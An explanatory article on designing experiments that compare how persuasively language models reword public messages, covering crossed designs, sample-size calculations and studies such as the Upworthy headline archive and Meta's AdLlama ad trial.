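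Suppose 80% of the flu notices in an experiment are formal and move readers by 2 points, while the other 20% are chatty and move readers by 4, for an average of 2.4 points. Giving each response to a formal notice a weight of 0.25 and each response to a chatty one a weight of 4 produces an expected average of 3.6 points for a model that writes chatty notices 80% of the time. Real texts don't fall into two types, so the researchers estimate the weights with a program that predicts which collection a text came from, or with a language model's estimates of how probable each text is.

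The researchers tested the method on comments from Reddit and from Gab, another social network, which crowd workers had judged hateful or not. On Reddit, internet slang, words about thinking and words about family had no significant effect on these judgements. After the researchers transported the effects to Gab, all three made a comment seem less hateful, which was consistent with estimates made directly from the Gab comments. The first way of finding the weights predicted the average judgement on Gab with an error of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for the second. A simpler method that only predicted a judgement for each Gab comment had an error of 0.35.

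Text-Transport averages over the same readers before and after the weighting, so it doesn't solve the audience problem. The transported result estimates how the crowd workers would react to Gab's comments, but Gab's users may react differently. The method estimates natural effects rather than isolated ones, and it needs a randomised experiment that includes texts like those in the target collection. Lin and colleagues say, for example, that it may be impossible to transport effects from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry.

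### How much audiences matter

Some studies suggest that the best wording depends on the reader. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin et al., 2017) found that emotional arguments were more convincing to conscientious, open and agreeable people. *Persuasion of the Undecided* (Longpre, Durmus and Cardie, 2019) found that, on a debate website, different features of the language predicted persuasion among users who began undecided and users who had already taken a side. The debate data are observational, so they don't show that these features caused the persuasion.

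Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The advertisements had small effects, which were similar in size for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used people's traits to choose which advertisement to show them. When all the messages addressed the same policy, this targeting beat the other strategies by an average of at least 70%, which suggests that different people responded best to different messages. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one trait brought no detectable improvement.

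These results are compatible, partly because an average across messages can hide differences in which message works best. Suppose text A moves one group by 3 points and another by 2, while text B moves the first group by 2 and the second by 3. Both groups move by 2.5 points on average, so they look equally persuadable, but a different text works better on each. Conversely, in the example of models X and Y, undecided readers moved much further than committed ones, but both groups responded better to Y.

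Comparing audiences also requires a large sample. The difference in an effect between two equal halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect takes sixteen times as many people. Small studies that examine many personality traits can find interactions by chance, and even large experiments can miss modest ones. An interaction too small to matter to a political campaign can still change the ranking of two models that differ by half a point.

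None of these studies tested whether one *model's* lead over another depends on the audience. The October 2026 comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues did, using simulated listeners. In one of its tests, fifteen models each tried to persuade two characters to eat less meat, one easy to persuade and the other hard. Each model had forty conversations of five rounds with each character. The models' rankings with the two characters had a correlation of −0.30.

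The correlation of −0.30 is weak evidence that the two rankings are opposed. With fifteen models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.27 if the true value is near zero, so chance could easily produce this result when the rankings are unrelated. The result is harder to reconcile with close agreement between the rankings, unless one set of scores was mostly noise, as could have happened if no model moved the hard character much. The combined score was fairly reliable, at 0.82, but most of that reliability could have come from the easy character.

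The evidence gives more reason to worry about testing models on different mixes of readers than about different models suiting different kinds of people. An unequal mix can reverse a ranking even if every reader prefers the same model, as it did for X and Y. Interactions between models and audiences may also be common, but the meat test is too small to show this and did not use human listeners. Testers can remove the first problem by giving every model the same mix of readers, and look for the second by reporting each model's score separately for undecided and committed readers.

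## A randomised experiment that gives every model the same comparisons

Differences in prompts, base texts or audiences can distort a ranking of models. One experiment can remove all three problems if every model rewrites the same base texts under the same prompts (statisticians call this a *crossed design*) and readers from a single pool get their texts at random.

### The design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether model A or model B is better at rewording public notices. The tester collects 200 notices on subjects from flu shots to recycling and lists the claims in each. The tester then takes prompts from real users' requests for more persuasive text and adds an instruction to keep every claim. Both models rewrite each notice, and checkers look for changes to the claims before any reader sees the rewrites.

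Some rewrites will fail the check, and models may refuse to write others. Dropping them would leave each model with a different set of notices. The tester can instead show readers the base text in those cases, as a sensible organisation would, and report each model's failure rate beside its score.

Each reader rates a statement such as "People over 65 should get a flu shot this year" from 0 to 100, reads one text, and rates the statement again. Every version of a notice carries the same organisation's name, and this attribution is accurate if the organisation agrees in advance to endorse all the versions.

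The experiment has five *arms*, or groups of texts. The table gives invented results.

| Arm | Average move towards the notice's position |
|---|---|
| Off-topic text | 0.5 |
| Base text | 4.0 |
| Human rewrite | 5.0 |
| Model A's rewrite | 5.5 |
| Model B's rewrite | 6.5 |

Readers of the off-topic text moved by 0.5 points without reading any argument, perhaps because they reconsidered when asked again. Subtracting that shift, the original notice moves readers by 3.5 points. Model A's wording adds 1.5 points to the original's effect and model B's adds 2.5, so B leads by 1 point. We could measure that lead without testing the original, but we couldn't tell whether the models had made the notices more or less persuasive. The human rewriter works under the same instructions and the same check, so we can see whether a gain of 1.5 points is more than an ordinary editor would achieve.

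Earlier studies have used several parts of this design.

| Part of the design | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Every model rewrites the same base texts | Pauli and colleagues, and Dementaviciute and colleagues, both with an automated scorer |
| Readers rate their agreement before and after, with human-written and off-topic texts for comparison | Röttger and colleagues |
| Every model gets more than one prompt | Chen and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues |
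| Every model's text carries the same stated source | Proposed here |
| Readers see only rewrites that keep the claims | Proposed here |
| The analysis lets the gap between models vary by claim and prompt | Proposed here |

### The statistical model

The analysis extends the simple sum behind the matched pair. Each reader's change in agreement is

change = average + arm + claim + prompt + source + reader + (arm × claim) + (arm × prompt) + (arm × source) + chance

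The first line of causes is included because some claims are easier to argue for and some readers are easier to persuade. A multiplication sign marks an interaction. For example, arm × claim is the extra success that model B has specifically with flu notices. The prompt terms apply only to the rewrites, because the base text wasn't written in response to a prompt.

Two contrasts matter most:

wording effect of model A = arm(A) − arm(base text)

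model difference = arm(B) − arm(A)

The claim, prompt and source terms cancel in the difference between models, as in any matched pair. The interaction terms remain, but they average out over many notices and prompts.

The tester estimates a separate number for each arm, because the question is about these particular models. Claims, prompts and readers are samples from larger groups, so the tester estimates how much the results vary across them. If each notice appears under only one organisation's name, the tester can't separate the source term from the claim term. Showing each text under a second name, as in the example of the health department and the pharmacy, would make it possible to separate them.

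Röttger and colleagues included terms for reader and proposition in their analysis of persuasion. A comparison of models also needs arm × claim and arm × prompt interaction terms. Without them, the analysis will treat a model's lead on a few subjects as a general lead.

### Why claims and prompts are samples

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the few words they tested as if they were the whole language. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made a similar criticism of social psychology in 2012. A study with thousands of participants can measure the effects of five stimuli very precisely and still provide little evidence about a sixth.

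The error can be large. Suppose two models are equally persuasive on average, but their difference varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 3 points. A tester picks five claims and assigns 6,270 readers to each model, and the readers' responses have a standard deviation of 20. An analysis that ignores the choice of claims will find a significant difference about 61% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Those differences would be real for the five claims tested, but most would disappear with a new set.

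Prompts raise the same problem, unless the tester cares about only one fixed template.

### How many readers and how many claims

A common target is 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference four times in five. With the usual 5% threshold, the difference must then be 2.8 times its standard error. If every claim gave the same model difference, the number of readers needed would be

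readers per arm = 2 × (2.8 × reader standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a difference of 1 point when the standard deviation is 20 requires 2 × (2.8 × 20 / 1)², or about 6,270, readers per arm.

If the difference varies across claims with a standard deviation of 3 points, the number of claims sets its own limit:

minimum claims = (2.8 × 3 / 1)² ≈ 71

With fewer than 71 claims, no number of readers gives 80% power. Even 71 is enough only with an almost unlimited supply of readers, because the two sources of error add up:

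(standard error)² = 3² / claims + 2 × 20² / readers per arm

| Claims | Readers needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 71 | About 1 million |
| 100 | 21,300 |
| 200 | 9,700 |
| 400 | 7,600 |

Doubling the number of claims from 100 to 200 reduces the number of readers needed by more than half. Testing many texts on a few readers each is usually better than testing a few texts on many readers.

Prompts add a third source of error. If the model difference also varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment needs at least 32 prompts. Running 32 prompts on 200 notices would produce 6,400 rewrites per model, and people would have to check every one for changed claims. Giving each notice its own prompt, the same for both models, would leave far fewer rewrites to check. With 200 notices and 200 prompts, the experiment needs about 12,800 readers per arm, or 64 for each text. The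 tester then can't tell whether an odd result came from the notice or the prompt, though using each prompt on two or three notices would help.

Two other changes would reduce the number of people needed, though not the number of claims. If each reader read one text from every arm, each on a different subject, as in the persuasion study by Röttger and colleagues, 12,800 people could fill all five arms. The analysis could also adjust for each reader's first rating. If final ratings have a spread of 20 points and correlate with first ratings at 0.8, this adjustment cuts the unexplained spread to 12 points and the basic requirement from 6,270 readers per arm to about 2,260.

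### Many arguments, few readers each

A British survey experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of claim. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, prepared 336 short arguments about 12 policy issues. Each argument used one of 14 rhetorical styles, such as an appeal to expertise, a metaphor or a personal attack, and every style appeared once on each side of every issue. In June 2019, 3,317 people each saw four pairs of arguments and said which in each pair was more persuasive. Each argument appeared in only 79 pairs on average, too few to judge it well alone, so the researchers used a *multilevel model*, which estimates each style's average strength and the spread around that average together.

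Personal attacks and metaphors did worst on average, and appeals to expertise probably did best. But arguments in the same style differed far more than the styles did. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for a sugar tax and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day, so an experiment on the sugar tax alone would have given a misleading account of them. A style that worked well in arguments for a policy also tended to work well in arguments against it (a correlation of 0.44), so some styles seem to suit some subjects.

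The choice of readers mattered less. The strength of the arguments correlated at 0.94 between people with and without degrees and at 0.88 between men and women, but at only 0.46 between Conservative and Labour voters. A political test should therefore report results by party.

In February 2020, Blumenau and Lauderdale tested whether arguments that people had judged persuasive would change other people's views. They gave 6,600 new participants either the strongest arguments for a policy with the weakest against it, or the reverse. Support differed between the two conditions by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 19 points for the sugar tax. The gap tended to be larger on issues where the first experiment's results had predicted a larger one. Pairwise judgements therefore have better evidence behind them than most automated scorers do, although this experiment compared the best arguments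 with the worst and is weaker evidence about arguments of similar strength.

Of the five premises behind a matched pair, this study best supports the last, that the result holds beyond the case tested, because it covers many subjects and kinds of voter. But it doesn't keep the claim fixed, because an appeal to expertise reports what a named organisation thinks, which adds a reason as well as changing the style.

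### Headlines on a live news site

Upworthy, an American media site, showed each visitor one of several previews of the same article, chosen at random, and counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. They include 538 million assignments and 8.2 million clicks, a rate of about 1.5%. Previews could differ in their pictures as well as their headlines, so a test of wording should compare only those with the same picture.

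Random assignment solves the exposure problem that weakens the Twitter pairs, but only within a single test, where both headlines are shown at the same time to the same stream of visitors. According to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy's staff believed that a popular article about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's admirers for a day, so a headline that 2% of visitors clicked on Monday may be no better than one that 1% clicked on Tuesday.

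Random assignment may have failed for part of the archive. A researcher noticed that some tests had shown their versions to suspiciously unequal numbers of visitors. Matias (2024) suggests that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, had served one version to everyone until the copy expired, and then another. The fault probably affected tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014, which make up 22% of the archive. The versions in those tests may therefore have reached people at different times, much as the paired tweets did. Research teams that had used the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and their findings held. Testers of language models should likewise check how many readers each version reached.

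Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, published their hypotheses about headline wording before they had most of the data, which made them less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a finding. Matias describes an analysis of 24,333 headline pairs from the archive's randomised tests, in which longer headlines, negative emotion words, and "a" or "an" all increased clicks. Tan and colleagues' older natural experiment had found that the same three features helped tweets. Positive words also helped tweets but reduced clicks in an analysis of 22,743 Upworthy tests, possibly because people like to pass on good news but click on bad news.

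Plain wording also seems to help. *Reading dies in complexity* used 7,371 headline tests that *The Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022 and concluded that readers prefer simple writing.

Headline tests may not hold the claim fixed, because two headlines for the same article can reveal different facts. They also measure clicks, which show interest, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding the fact that would have informed the reader. Upworthy's editors watched the results as they came in and stopped each test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

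### Two models writing Facebook ads

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which Meta compared two language models in a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Both came from the same small Llama 2 model. The researchers trained one to imitate a selection of ads and gave the other, AdLlama, further training to write text that gets clicks.

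AdLlama's training relied on matched pairs. The researchers took old ads in which an advertiser had changed the text but kept the picture, title and target audience the same, and marked the version with the higher click rate as the winner. A scoring program trained on these pairs was better at ranking similar texts than one trained on single ads and their click rates. Tan and colleagues had found much the same with tweets. The researchers then used the scoring program to train AdLlama, rewarding text that it scored highly. They also had to penalise length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

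For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two models. Advertisers given AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those given the other model. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, the relative increase was 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

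This trial strongly supports the premise that an effect holds for other sources, because it averages over thousands of businesses. Randomising the advertisers also balances their fame and products. The trial supports the other premises less well. The tool could add selling points, so the claims in an ad could change. Meta's software chose who saw each ad, and the trial measured clicks.

The trial also measures more than the models' writing. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's software more texts to choose from. Even if the two models wrote equally well, the best of six versions would usually beat the best of five. The result is therefore a good estimate of what the better tool does for an advertiser, but a less reliable estimate of how much better AdLlama's wording is.

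### How large wording effects usually are

Wording effects tend to be small and inconsistent. Meta-analyses have covered 1,149 studies of 30 choices such as whether to tell a story or give statistics, and whether to stress gains or losses. The typical difference between the two options is a correlation of about 0.10, or about 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of results to expect from a new study includes effects in both directions. A typical range runs from about 6 points in favour of the option that is usually less persuasive to 16 points in favour of the other.

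Four points is probably too high for wording alone. Several of the 30 choices change a message's claims, such as how much evidence it gives, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The 7-point gap that Blumenau and Lauderdale found also overstates a typical effect, because it comes from strengthening one side's case while weakening the other's. Changing one side accounts for about half of the gap, and their arguments also differed in content. AI-assisted paragraphs had a 1.41-point advantage in the test by Röttger and colleagues, which again allowed some freedom to add reasons.

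A good rewrite with fixed claims might therefore add a point or two to a competent base text, and two leading models might differ by less than a point. These are guesses from studies with other designs, but they suggest that the 1-point difference in the sample-size calculation is a realistic, perhaps optimistic, target. Detecting half a point would take four times as many readers and four times as many claims.

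The assumed variation across claims may also be too low. The range of results for the 30 message choices corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 5 points between studies. If the gap between two models varied by 5 points from claim to claim, the minimum number of claims would rise from 71 to 196. The gap could well vary less than that if the two models polish a text in similar ways. A pilot with a few dozen claims would give a rough estimate of the variation before the tester pays for the full experiment.

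### What the design costs

Paid participants give a text more attention than it would get in ordinary life. Most will read a flu notice to the end because that is their task, while many residents will delete it after a few words. If only one resident in five reads the notice, a 1-point lead among readers shrinks to 0.2 points across the city. Wording may also affect whether people start reading, and an experiment that puts the text in front of them can't measure that. Upworthy's tests include this step, because some previews sat at the bottom of the page, where many visitors never saw them.

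Measuring opinions straight after reading has a similar weakness. Blumenau and Lauderdale point out that their estimates cover only short-term exposure. Asking the same readers again a month later would show which gains last, although some would drop out and the sample would have to be larger.

The design also covers only single messages. In a conversation, each reply depends on what the other person has written, so two models soon face different questions and no longer make the same claims. A model that is good at editing notices may therefore be mediocre at arguing in a conversation.

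People read more naturally in a field test, but it raises an ethical problem because telling them about the test would change how they respond. Matias and colleagues note that academic researchers in the United States must follow federal rules on research with people, whereas headline writers can run experiments without a committee's approval. The risk depends largely on the texts. A health department that was going to send a flu notice anyway does little harm by sending two accurate versions, each approved by a doctor. Testing false or manipulative messages on people who haven't agreed to take part would be much harder to defend. Those tests need willing participants who are told the truth afterwards, even if they read less naturally.

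An off-topic paragraph about lighthouses takes a survey reader only a minute, but using one as the control in the field could mean that thousands of people over 65 never hear about a free flu shot. The department could leave out the control arm and still compare the two models, or send those residents the real notice in time for a later clinic.
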